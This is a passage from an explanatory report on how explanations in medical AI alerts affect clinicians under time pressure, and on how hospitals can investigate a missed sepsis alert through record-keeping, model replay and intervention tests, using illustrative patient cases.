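More recent studies confirm that AI advice influences clinicians, but their findings on what explanations add are mixed. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a 2025 physical simulation study, physicians prescribed before and after seeing an AI's suggestion, and they changed the prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Physicians whose first doses were far from the average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe suggestion, so a hospital couldn't use prescribing habits to identify who was at risk of accepting one.

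Only eight studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, had a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it because the neurosurgeons saw the heatmaps last.

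Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4 (released in 2023).

| Output that radiologists saw | Average length | Accuracy of the output itself | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
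|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points, not significant |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists were 7.2 percentage points more accurate with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning than with its diagnosis alone. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75% when it didn't), so simply copying its answers would have produced a five-point gap. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds, the advantage over the plain diagnosis fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The explanation may well have helped, but by less than 7.2 points.

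It is also 189 words long, which takes about 50 seconds to read at 230 words a minute. That would leave the nurse responding to Patient A's alert about ten seconds to think.

### What a shorter deadline changes

None of the experiments above compared hurried clinicians with unhurried ones. Laxar and colleagues gave everyone the same four hours for 59 patients, or about four minutes each. They expected physicians to rely more on the advice as they tired during the session. The median time per patient fell from 198 seconds for the first patient to 152 for the last, but the weight physicians gave the advice stayed level.

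In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues varied the time pressure on 28 pathology experts as they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. AI advice improved performance overall, but it also led experts to abandon initially correct estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make them more severe, because hurried experts relied more on the wrong advice.

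That result may not apply to alerts. An expert who estimates a percentage can shift towards a wrong figure by any amount, but the nurse either calls the doctor or doesn't. For a yes-or-no decision, the frequency of reversals matters most, and reversals didn't become more frequent in this small group.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2024) tested AI assistance on logic puzzles instead of medical cases. Time pressure changed which forms of assistance were most useful, and people prone to overreliance used the assistance differently from others. A hospital that tests its explanation panel on volunteers with plenty of time could therefore choose the wrong design for clinicians who must decide quickly.

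### Faithful, random and misleading reasons

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert varied the fidelity of a classifier's explanations. Their 286 online participants, who were not clinicians, labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a classifier's answers. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw the four words in each tweet that had most influenced the classifier highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlighting. To check fidelity, the researchers gave each classifier only the four highlighted words. The classifiers repeated their original answers at least 97% of the time with the most influential words, compared with 72% to 77% with the random ones.

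The table gives the results for the two better classifiers. "Followed mistakes" is the share of opportunities in which participants changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one.

| Highlighted words | Trust, 97% classifier | Followed mistakes, 97% classifier | Trust, 76% classifier | Followed mistakes, 76% classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2.7 | 36% | 2.6 | 12% |
| Random | 2.7 | 17% | 2.2 | 13% |
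| None | 3.0 | 6% | 2.6 | 11% |

Highlighting random words lowered trust in the 76% classifier, so people notice some nonsense. But highlighting faithful words did not protect participants from its mistakes, and with the 97% classifier, overreliance was highest when the highlighted words were faithful, possibly because a true account of a mistake can make it look sensible. For example, if a friend swears affectionately in a tweet and the classifier marks it as offensive, highlighting the swear word is both faithful and persuasive. The 36% figure is uncertain because each participant saw only about one mistake from the 97% classifier. Still, if clinicians reacted the same way, the ward's panel could do net harm even with perfect fidelity, because its whole benefit in the decision model came from helping staff reject wrong advice.

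Nagendran and colleagues cite two other discouraging results. In a non-clinical experiment, people moved further towards an AI's answer when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no difference. In a study of psychiatric prescribing, explanations did not prevent deliberately poor recommendations from misleading clinicians.

None of these experiments varied both fidelity and time pressure in clinicians, the combination that matters most for a bedside panel. We can therefore only guess from separate findings how an unfaithful reason affects a hurried nurse. An experiment to test this would not be hard to run. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers made false explanations for ten cases by shuffling the inputs and their contributions, and didn't tell the clinicians.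 A hospital could do the same with recorded sepsis alerts, giving some staff one minute and others ten. Experts in the insulin study checked that no false reason matched a plausible clinical situation, but Patient A's "high lactate" is dangerous because it is plausible, so the hospital's test would need subtler errors.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

An emergency call about a cardiac arrest is one of the closest real parallels to the nurse's one-minute decision. Once the patient's heart stops, every minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of survival, and survival is unlikely after 15 minutes. The dispatcher can't see the patient and has to decide from a bystander's answers whether to start giving instructions. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) discuss software used in Copenhagen that listens to these calls and alerts the dispatcher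 when it detects a possible arrest. Under the protocol, the dispatcher then asks again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The alert includes no reason or confidence level.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the software in a randomised trial. When it suspected an arrest, a random draw decided whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Among 654 confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, but the difference was not significant. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average either way.

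The software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests across all 169,049 calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. If dispatchers had acted on every alert they saw, they would have recognised 22 more arrests and recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner.

Dispatchers had an understandable reason to dismiss alerts, since only 17.8% were correct. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests over the study and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest.

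Amann and colleagues, two of whom helped create the software, think it may also have lost the dispatchers' trust because it didn't explain its alerts. They imagine a version that highlights the words in the conversation that most influenced the alert. Dispatchers could then see whether a phrase they had dismissed was important, or whether the software had reacted to something trivial. They argue that without such reasons, a dispatcher can only obey or ignore the alert, so the software drives the decision more than it supports it.

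The protocol weakens that argument because it lets the dispatcher ask "Is he breathing normally?" again, which tests the alert more directly than any highlighted word could. Highlighting might still help the dispatcher choose what to ask. If the software highlighted "he's snoring", the dispatcher could ask about the sound, since gasping after a cardiac arrest can resemble snoring.

The software analyses the dispatcher's questions as well as the caller's answers, so an alert may partly reflect the dispatcher's existing suspicion of an arrest. Faithful highlighting would show this by marking the dispatcher's words. Marking only the caller's words would make the alert look like independent confirmation, just as "high lactate" does for Patient A.

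Even sound, easily grasped explanations take time, which is a valid argument against including them, although Amann and colleagues also say there would be no such argument if explanations like these were available. If highlighting took five seconds to compute and five to read (illustrative figures), it would use up half of the 20 seconds that the software could save. A confidence level would take less time because the software already calculates a probability of arrest every second and compares it with a threshold. The dispatcher currently sees only whether the probability has crossed that threshold. Nobody in the trial saw a reason or a probability, so the trial doesn't show whether either would have changed what dispatchers did.

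### What clinicians ask for

Interviews show what clinicians would like to see, which is different from what improves their decisions. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024. Half wanted simple, short and optional explanations. Six asked for the level of certainty or a warning of possible bias, and ten wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate. Two said the need for explanations depends on experience, with junior staff needing them more.

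The researchers also showed the clinicians alerts that two methods explained differently. The disagreement didn't trouble the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. One nurse said that a poor explanation wouldn't stop them from taking a warning seriously and examining the patient. This is sensible at the bedside and would limit the harm from an unfaithful explanation. But every alert in these scenarios was correct, so the clinicians never had to decide whether a poor explanation was a sign of a false alarm.

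Speed also shaped preferences in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026). Haas, Högemann and Thomas showed 15 German professionals, mostly cardiologists, three explanations of the same predicted risk of worsening heart failure: a bar chart of SHAP values, a table of what-if scenarios, and a short rule. Twelve ranked the bar chart first. They liked its quick overview, although some had to ask what a SHAP value was, and they wanted normal ranges and changes over time added. Seven criticised the what-if table as slow to read. McDermid and colleagues recommend what-if explanations for clinicians at the moment of decision, so there is some tension between what clinicians could learn from an explanation and what they have time to read.

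One cardiologist approved of the bar chart because it "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". The cardiologist was judging whether the chart was plausible, and would have approved of Patient A's panel for the same reason.

Clinicians may also have little use for an explanation if they doubt the alert will change anything. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study in which 180 nurses and 107 other providers assessed 362 sepsis alerts. It reports that 30% of the nurses and 9% of the other providers said an alert had prompted a change in management. A better explanation panel would have to help in the cases where alerts already change management, or make such changes more common.

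### Does an explanation help only if the reader can check it?

Many of the disappointing results would make sense if explanations helped only readers who could verify them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposing that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. If an explanation takes as much effort to check as the task itself, people have no reason to check it. An explanation that makes checking much easier should reduce overreliance.

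Five experiments tested whether people over-rely on AI when checking its answers takes too much effort for the benefit. The 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance. In harder ones they reduced it, because checking the AI's answer took much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. If people weigh effort against benefit in this way, a deadline should make overreliance worse, because they have less time to spare for checking, unless the explanation makes checking faster.

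A sepsis alert is harder to check than a route through a maze, which anyone can follow to see whether it reaches the exit. If the alert cites a high lactate, a nurse can look up the patient's result and confirm that it is high, but that doesn't show that the model used it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) makes this point about generated reasons in general. Reading a transparent score can be part of verifying it, but a separately generated rationale is one more output to verify, and urgent decisions leave little opportunity to do so.

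In the chest-radiograph experiment, boxes on the image made physicians more accurate when the AI's advice was correct, but also led them to accept the advice faster whether it was right or wrong. The study's term for this is "reliance without verification". If an AI is usually right, an explanation can improve average results just by making people agree with it sooner, but it then offers no protection when the AI is wrong.

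Being able to check is not enough either. Clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues could see that the biased model had highlighted bone density, but this didn't protect them from its wrong advice. They may not have known what the highlighting implied, or they may not have looked. A narrower claim holds up better: an explanation exposes wrong advice if it leads the reader to check something whose result would differ if the advice were wrong, and if the reader knows how to use that result.

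An explanation must be more faithful to the model when a nurse's check refutes a listed reason than when it confirms one. Suppose Patient A's panel lists fast breathing, and the nurse counts 28 breaths a minute. That finding justifies calling the doctor whether or not the model used it. But if the laboratory corrects Patient A's lactate to normal, the nurse might dismiss the alert, even though the score would still be 61. A refuted reason helps the nurse judge the alert only if the panel correctly shows how much that reason contributed to the score.

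### What a nurse can use in a minute

A panel for urgent use therefore has room for perhaps three things: how often such alerts are right, which inputs are missing or suspect, and one reason the nurse can check on the spot. An illustrative panel for Patient A follows.

| On the screen | What the nurse can do within a minute | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| "About 40 in 100 alerts at this score are true" | Decide how much effort a check is worth | The hospital worked out the figure on different patients |
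| "Temperature last measured six hours ago" | Take it again | Nothing, if the record is right, but it may have had little effect on the score |
| "Fast breathing, 9 points" | Count the breaths for 30 seconds | The model relied on something else |

The first two entries don't depend on an explanation method. A hospital can check the 40 in 100 figure against past patients' outcomes, and software can read the time of the last temperature from the record. Only the third entry, the list of reasons, can contain explanation errors, which is a good reason to keep it short.

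Confidence levels still need to be displayed with care. The researchers in the chest-radiograph experiment randomly chose the confidence levels that the AI displayed. Boxes helped physicians who weren't radiologists only when the confidence was high, and helped radiologists only when it was low. (The researchers also drew tighter boxes for high confidence, so the confidence level may not have caused these differences.) Greengrass warns that a confidence display may reassure people instead of informing them if it ignores missing data. A score of 64 based on yesterday's observations doesn't deserve the same confidence as one based on a full set.

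A reason the nurse can check quickly may be more useful to display than the one with the most points. Lactate has the most points on Patient A's panel, but a new result requires a blood sample and takes longer than the nurse has. Breathing rate adds fewer points, but the nurse can count it immediately. If the nurse has just counted it, heart rate would be more useful. The panel should still mention that a colleague ordered the lactate test, because the nurse may be able to find out why just by asking them.

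A flag for missing inputs could also cover patients who never trigger an alert. Greengrass cautions that staff must not treat the absence of an alert as evidence against a diagnosis. Patient B's score of 43 gave staff no reason to open a panel, but the ward's patient list could have shown "no lactate result" beside the score all night.

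## How a post-incident review establishes what the system did and why

Patient B did have a lactate test. A doctor took the blood at 00:50, and at 01:10 the laboratory measured a raised level of 3.8 (normal is below about 2). The result then sat in a message queue until 06:05, by which time Patient B was in septic shock. The software calculated the score 20 times in between without it. (The case and its numbers are illustrative, as before.)

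The review team knows none of this when it meets three weeks later. It has a chart, a low score and a stored panel that gives normal temperature and normal blood pressure as the reasons. To get from there to the message queue, it works through eight steps:

1. Preserve the records and the exact software.
2. Reconstruct the timeline, including when each item reached the software.
3. Replay the model, which means running the same version again on the recorded inputs, and confirm that it reproduces the original output.
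4. List candidate causes, using more than one explanation method.
5. Run an intervention test on each candidate.
6. Look for the same cause in similar cases.
7. Trace the cause back to data, design or workflow.
8. Make the repair and check that it works.

### Records to preserve

Somebody should copy the records on the day a colleague reports the event, because the software may soon change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received version updates.

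The most detailed official model of what to record comes from aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s 2024 *Concept Paper* covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under its objective EXP-09, the applicant, usually the developer, should provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user.

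Five "means of compliance" set detailed requirements for recording. Recording must start automatically, no later than when the system starts, and continue for as long as the system runs. For routine monitoring, the data must show the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour, and people entitled to the data must get timely, complete access. For accident investigation, the data must be enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, identify when communication between system and user broke down, and find any unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident. This may require recordings of voices or images of the user's workstation. The storage must hold data for long periods without power, and investigators must get the tools and documentation to convert the data into readable form.

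Continuous recording matters for Patient B because there was no alert. A hospital that stores details only when an alert fires would have nothing to review.

EASA presents the paper as a first set of objectives, not yet as definitive guidance. The five means of compliance don't mention the model version or the alert threshold, and a hospital needs both. On the ward, the software converts the model's raw output, which runs from 0 to 1, to the score on the screen. An output of 0.50 appears as 60, the alert threshold, while Patient B's 0.18 appeared as 43.

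| What to store | Patient B's record | Why the review needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the software received them | No lactate result | The chart now contains one |
| Times of measurement and of arrival | Lactate sampled 00:50, measured 01:10, arrived 06:05 | A result can exist for hours before the software gets it |
| Model and software versions | Version 3.2 | The hospital has since installed 3.3 |
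| Threshold and score conversion | 0.50, shown as 60 | Staff can change a threshold without changing the model |
| Every output, with or without an alert | 0.18, shown as 43 | The replay has to match it |
| The explanation as displayed | Normal temperature, normal blood pressure | A recalculated panel may differ |
| What the clinician did | Night doctor opened the panel at 03:20 and planned to visit at 06:00 | It links the output to the patient's care |

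The closest hospital counterparts are proposals from researchers. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes MedLog, a protocol that creates a record each time an AI model interacts with a person, another algorithm or an automated workflow. Each record has nine fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The researchers applied it in four deployments in the US, Switzerland and Vietnam. One of these predicts deterioration in intensive care, and its records showed that staff ordered more laboratory tests after alerts. MedLog can save storage by sampling according to risk, but a hospital that used this option would have to make sure it kept low scores like Patient B's.

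*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the conferences at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without blaming individuals. Clinicians who report an event describe the tool, the input, the output and what a safe output would have been. Investigators later add the tool's version and configuration, the origin and completeness of the data, and whether logs were available. This division is sensible, since a nurse can't be expected to find out which software version was running. Two clinicians who applied the scheme to five illustrative medication cases agreed on all 20 classifications, but nobody has yet tested it prospectively in hospitals.

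Neither proposal gives the displayed explanation a field of its own, so a hospital that adopts one should add it.

The recorder doesn't have to be part of the AI system, and EASA notes that a separate one is often preferable. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for robots in which all information passes through, or is copied to, one central component. That component can give a short explanation in an emergency and keep the information needed for a longer one. A ward could similarly use its bedside panel for short explanations and its log to keep the information for longer ones.

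### Reconstructing the timeline

The chart files Patient B's lactate result under 00:50, when the doctor took the blood. Anyone who opens the chart three weeks later sees a high lactate five hours before the shock and may conclude that the software or the staff ignored it. The timeline therefore needs to show both when each item happened and when it became available to the software or to a person.

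| Time | Event | Available to the software? | Available to ward staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:50 | Doctor takes blood for a lactate test | No | Yes, to that doctor |
| 01:10 | Laboratory measures 3.8 | No | No |
| 01:15 | Output 0.18, shown as 43 | Yes | Yes |
| 03:20 | Night doctor opens the panel | Yes, in the access log | Yes |
| 05:40 | Nurse finds that blood pressure has collapsed | No, until the next score | Yes |
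| 06:05 | Lactate result arrives | Yes | Yes |

The order for the test didn't reach the software either, because on this ward the order and the result travel in the same message.

### Replaying the model

The team first runs version 3.2 on Patient B's current chart and gets 0.61, which is over the threshold, whereas the score logged that night was 0.18. The scores differ because the replay used different inputs, so the mismatch is not evidence that the software malfunctioned. When the engineers load the inputs as the software originally received them, it reproduces all 20 recorded outputs exactly. The team can then change one thing at a time and attribute any difference in the output to that change.

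Researchers who study failures of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, require this check before accepting a causal claim. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) rerun every recorded action and verify that each observation matches the original before they change anything. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs, and criticises earlier methods that don't report one.

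An exact match between the rerun and the original output is realistic for a sepsis model that runs on the hospital's own computers, but harder to get from language models on a vendor's servers. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) explains that these models' output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because the order of rounding and the number of requests processed together affect the arithmetic. Shah therefore reports how often the replay matches the original action. If a rerun matches only 80% of the time, the team has to repeat each test many times and compare rates.

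The replay must also include the steps that prepare the data. A team interviewed for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) discovered after a few months that one of its filters had excluded a quarter of its data. A replay that fed already prepared data into the model would not expose that kind of fault.

### Listing candidate causes

The two reasons in the stored panel are the first candidate explanations. The engineers then run KernelSHAP overnight. It ranks a normal breathing rate highest and puts lactate's contribution close to zero.

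That result is accurate, but it comes from the wrong comparison. The calculation compares Patient B with an average ward patient, and most patients on a surgical ward have no lactate test, so Patient B's lack of one makes no difference. When the engineers instead compare Patient B with similar patients who barely reached the alert threshold, most of whom had the test, the missing lactate ranks first. A search for the smallest change that would have triggered an alert also identifies the missing lactate.

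An engineer can find the same candidate from the timeline, without an explanation method, by listing everything that is in the chart now but was missing from the inputs at the time. For Patient B, the list has two entries, lactate and potassium, because both results were in the same queue. The team should also list recent changes to the software, the threshold and the ward's procedures, which an attribution can't include because they aren't inputs.

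AI models can help draw up the list. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the full records of 62 failed agent runs in a simulated retail office and asked each to name one step and a better action for it. The best model's suggestions raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Such suggestions are useful candidates, but the team still has to test them, because no model could repair five of the failures. Mui and colleagues would let AI assist a review but leave the final classification to people.

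### Running the intervention tests

Each test starts from the confirmed replay and changes one item.

| Change to the 01:15 inputs | Output | Score on screen | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.18 | 43 | No |
| Breathing rate raised from 16 to 26 | 0.24 | 47 | No |
| Temperature and blood pressure both made abnormal | 0.27 | 49 | No |
| Late potassium result restored | 0.18 | 43 | No |
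| Late lactate result of 3.8 restored | 0.61 | 65 | Yes |
| Lactate test added with a normal result | 0.54 | 62 | Yes |

The temperature and blood pressure test changes two items because the stored panel offered them as a joint reason.

The attribution was right that breathing rate contributed to the low score. But fast breathing wouldn't have triggered an alert, and Patient B was breathing normally at 01:15, so there was nothing to fix in that reading. For each candidate cause, the team has to check both whether changing it changes the output and whether something was wrong with it.

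The potassium test checks that the alert doesn't depend on the mere arrival of a late result. Canale and Soulis use a stricter control because their agents behave partly at random. They rerun the agent five times with the replacement action and five times with the original one, then subtract the original action's success rate from the replacement's. Without this subtraction, successes that the agent would have had anyway would count as evidence for the diagnosis.

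The last row in the table changes the finding because it shows that a normal lactate result would also have triggered the alert. Of the 22 points, 19 come from the presence of the test and only 3 from the high value. Patient A's panel had the same problem. The delayed result explains Patient B's low score, but the model also gives a lower risk score whenever the test is absent, including for patients whose doctors never order one.

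Restoring the result shows only that the software would have sent an alert at 01:15. It doesn't show that staff would have acted on it or that Patient B would have avoided shock. The team's report should state that the alert would have been sent and that its effect on the outcome is unknown.

### When two causes are each sufficient

Testing one change at a time fails when either of two faults alone would have prevented the alert. Suppose the ward had also raised its threshold from 0.50 to 0.65 to reduce false alarms.

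| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate late, output 0.18 | No alert | No alert |
| Lactate on time, output 0.61 | Alert | No alert |

One repair is enough to produce an alert in the lower half of the right-hand column and the upper half of the left. In the top right, where both faults are present, neither repair produces an alert alone, so a team that tested the repairs separately would conclude that neither fault had prevented the alert. This is the either-input problem from the discussion of measures, except that a threshold replaces one input.

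The team can solve this by testing combinations of candidates. Eight candidates form 28 pairs and 256 combinations of all sizes. If the model takes a millisecond per run, testing all 256 takes about a quarter of a second. Each additional candidate doubles the total number of combinations, so the team may have to test only pairs when the list is long.

Shah describes the opposite error. When a failure needs two steps to go wrong together, testing each alone makes both look fully responsible, and their effects add up to about twice the total. Shah divides the blame with Shapley values. In a constructed case with two such steps and an irrelevant third, the method assigned them 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. A hospital could run the same kind of check by planting a fault in a test copy of its software. But two equally important faults get equal shares whether the hospital must repair both or only one.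 Reviewers can tell which from the table of combinations.

### What the doctor saw

Patient B's score gave no reason to open the panel, but the night doctor opened it at 03:20 because the nurse thought the patient looked pale. The two reasons on the panel were both reassuring, and the doctor decided that a visit at 06:00 would be soon enough.

The review needs this panel, even though it described the model poorly, because it helps explain the doctor's decision. If the team had only the accurate explanation, it might ask why the doctor disregarded a missing lactate result, when nothing on the screen showed that it was missing. The team also needs the accurate explanation, which helps explain the score. Without it, the team might ask the developers to change how the model handles temperature.

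The review must use the panel as it appeared that night, because a recalculated one may list different reasons or use the layout of version 3.3. An entry in the access log does not prove that the doctor read the panel. It also doesn't prove that the panel affected the decision, since explanations have often left clinicians' decisions unchanged in experiments. The team should interview the doctor early and ask about their thinking at the time before showing them the corrected explanation.

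Knowing the outcome makes the warning signs look plainer than they were. Reviewers can reduce this hindsight bias by showing the 03:20 screen to other doctors, mixed with screens from patients who stayed well, without revealing who became ill. If most of them would also have waited, the decision was a normal response to the information available.

Canale and Soulis found a similar gap in AI models. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was among the best at diagnosing failed runs afterwards, when the failure was already known. It was the weakest of five at supervising runs as they unfolded, before the outcome was known. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower live than it did afterwards. A convincing explanation after an event is weak evidence that somebody could have prevented it.

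### Checking similar cases

A single miss doesn't show that a model is faulty. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out not to have it. That isn't enough to establish a malfunction, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a one-in-five chance that the patient is healthy. If the device gave 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 were ill, it would be miscalibrated. Patient B's 0.18 is also a probability, so that patient's outcome alone can't show that the model was faulty.

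The team therefore collects the records of every patient in the hospital group who developed sepsis in the past year, identifying them by clinical diagnosis so that inclusion doesn't depend on the software's alerts.

| Lactate | Sepsis cases without an alert | Sepsis cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Result arrived late | 24 | 6 |
| No test | 17 | 14 |
| Result arrived on time | 9 | 130 |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

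Results arrived late in 48% of the missed cases and 4% of the others. When the engineers replay the 24 missed cases that had late results, this time with the result restored, 20 cross the threshold. They then add a normal lactate result to the records of the 17 untested patients, and 11 cross the threshold even though a normal result doesn't indicate illness. This confirms the design problem, which repairing the message queue can't solve.

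According to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*, researchers examined 166,943 children's visits to eight New York emergency departments that used a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software. The model identified 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, but only 22% of those in Black children. It also did worse for children under five and in smaller hospitals. A review of one missed child would have been very unlikely to find these patterns. The article doesn't explain them, so an investigator would still need replays to find out whether missing tests, different vital signs or something else lowered the scores.

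The model's negative predictive value of 99% is weak reassurance, although TechTarget says it means clinicians can be nearly certain that a child without an alert doesn't have sepsis. Only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis, so software that never sent an alert would have been right about 99.9% of visits.

### Tracing the cause to data, design or workflow

Restoring the lactate result repairs the alert, but it doesn't explain why the result was late. Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can work without addressing the earliest cause. The team traces the message back and finds that Patient B had changed wards that evening. The laboratory's software held results addressed to the old ward until a clerk released them in the morning. In 22 of the 24 missed cases with late results, the patient had also changed wards within the previous day.

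Sebin and Karaman Sebin trace harm through five stages: an upstream weakness, the AI's behaviour, the human response, the resulting decision and the injury. The stages help a team avoid stopping at the first fault it finds.

| Stage | Finding for Patient B | Possible repair | Who would make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream weakness | Queue held results after a change of ward | Route results by patient, not by ward | Laboratory and hospital IT |
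| AI behaviour | Model treated the absence of a test as reassuring | Retrain, or send no score without the test | Developer |
| Human response | Panel didn't mention the missing result; the first doctor didn't hand over the pending test | Show missing inputs; list pending tests at handover | Developer; ward managers |
| Decision | Night doctor waited until 06:00 | Let the nurse's concern prompt an earlier visit | Ward managers |
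| Injury | Septic shock | None at this stage | None |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, instead sort causes into three groups: those built into the system, those in its surroundings, and errors in how it understood or carried out the task. They admit that the line between system and surroundings can blur, and advise investigators to use whichever category helps to identify a remedy. An engineer could call the ward's queue, for example, part of the software or part of its environment. Either way, someone should be responsible for the repair. Mui and colleagues ask that every review include a corrective action, an accountable person, a deadline and a follow-up plan.

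Several findings in the table have nothing to do with the model's calculations, and even a perfect explanation of the 0.18 would not have covered the handover. Such findings are normal for hospital software. *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* stresses that safety problems rarely come from one isolated technical fault.

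### When the team can't replay the record

Reviewers may be unable to replay a decision fully because the vendor deleted the old version of the system or the hospital stored only the final score. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes grading each recorded decision by whether replay is possible, degraded or impossible, and listing the missing evidence. The grades were developed for AI agents, but they suit a hospital too.

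| Replay | Example for Patient B | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Version 3.2, inputs and outputs all stored | The late lactate accounted for the missing alert |
| Degraded | Version and outputs stored, but not when results arrived | The output of 0.18 fits a missing lactate and doesn't fit one that arrived on time |
| Impossible | Vendor has deleted version 3.2 | A late lactate is a plausible cause that nobody can test |

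A degraded replay can still be informative. The engineers can try every plausible set of inputs and keep those that reproduce the recorded output. If none of these includes the lactate result, the team can be fairly confident that the system didn't have it. If some include it and others don't, the team has to report both possibilities.

When replay is impossible, running version 3.3 on the old inputs shows how the hospital's current software would treat such a patient. This is useful, but it isn't evidence of what version 3.2 did. Mui and colleagues would let the review go ahead, record the gap as a limitation and, where relevant, treat it as a governance weakness to be fixed separately. For example, the hospital might require the vendor to keep every version used on patients.

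### Preliminary findings and the check on the repair

The ward has to protect patients before the final report is ready. After the timeline and the replay, the team can state as fact that the software scored Patient B without a lactate result that existed. It can also ask staff to reassess by hand anyone with no lactate result on the system. It should label the cause as provisional until it has finished the intervention tests and compared similar cases. A first report to a regulator may be due before then.

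First reports tend to stay on record after the investigation ends. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who got a negative result from HeartFlow, a heart analysis service, in January 2019 and later had serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the result was a false negative. The FDA's database lists the event as an injury, although HeartFlow's investigation found that the error came from an analyst, not the software. A hospital should date its preliminary and final findings separately and correct the earlier entry wherever it has sent it.

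To check the repair, the engineers replay the whole year with every lactate result delivered on time. The software sends 20 alerts for cases it had missed and 30 for patients who didn't have sepsis. Two in five of these new alerts are correct, the same rate as before, so the ward can probably accept the extra calls. The engineers also confirm that scores stay the same for patients whose results were never late.

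A replay can't show whether the new message route works in practice, so the hospital sends test results for dummy patients who have just changed wards, then monitors how long real patients' results take to arrive after measurement. Retraining the model to rely less on whether anyone ordered a test is a larger job, because the hospital has to validate the new version from the beginning in case the change makes other patients' scores worse.

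### Safety learning and legal liability

A safety review and a lawsuit can need the same log for different purposes. EASA's recording objective serves official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents rather than establish individual responsibility. Mui and colleagues want hospital reviews to have the same aim, and note that US law may protect material from a review as "patient safety work product" if the hospital conducts the review within a qualifying system. Staff are more likely to admit that a panel reassured them if the admission won't be used against them.

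Litigation can also keep evidence from people who could learn from it. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, examined TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Two patients who had strokes are suing its distributor, Acclarent, and others, alleging that AI in the system contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Reuters couldn't review the surgeon's records in one case or the supporting material in the other because courts had restricted access to both.

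Harmed patients have a fair claim to know what happened, so a hospital shouldn't use a confidential review to hide the facts. It makes sense to keep the logs, the timeline and the replay results separate from the staff's candid discussion. Everyone with a legitimate interest, including a court, can then examine the same facts, while the discussion keeps whatever protection the law gives it.

### What investigations of real incidents have established

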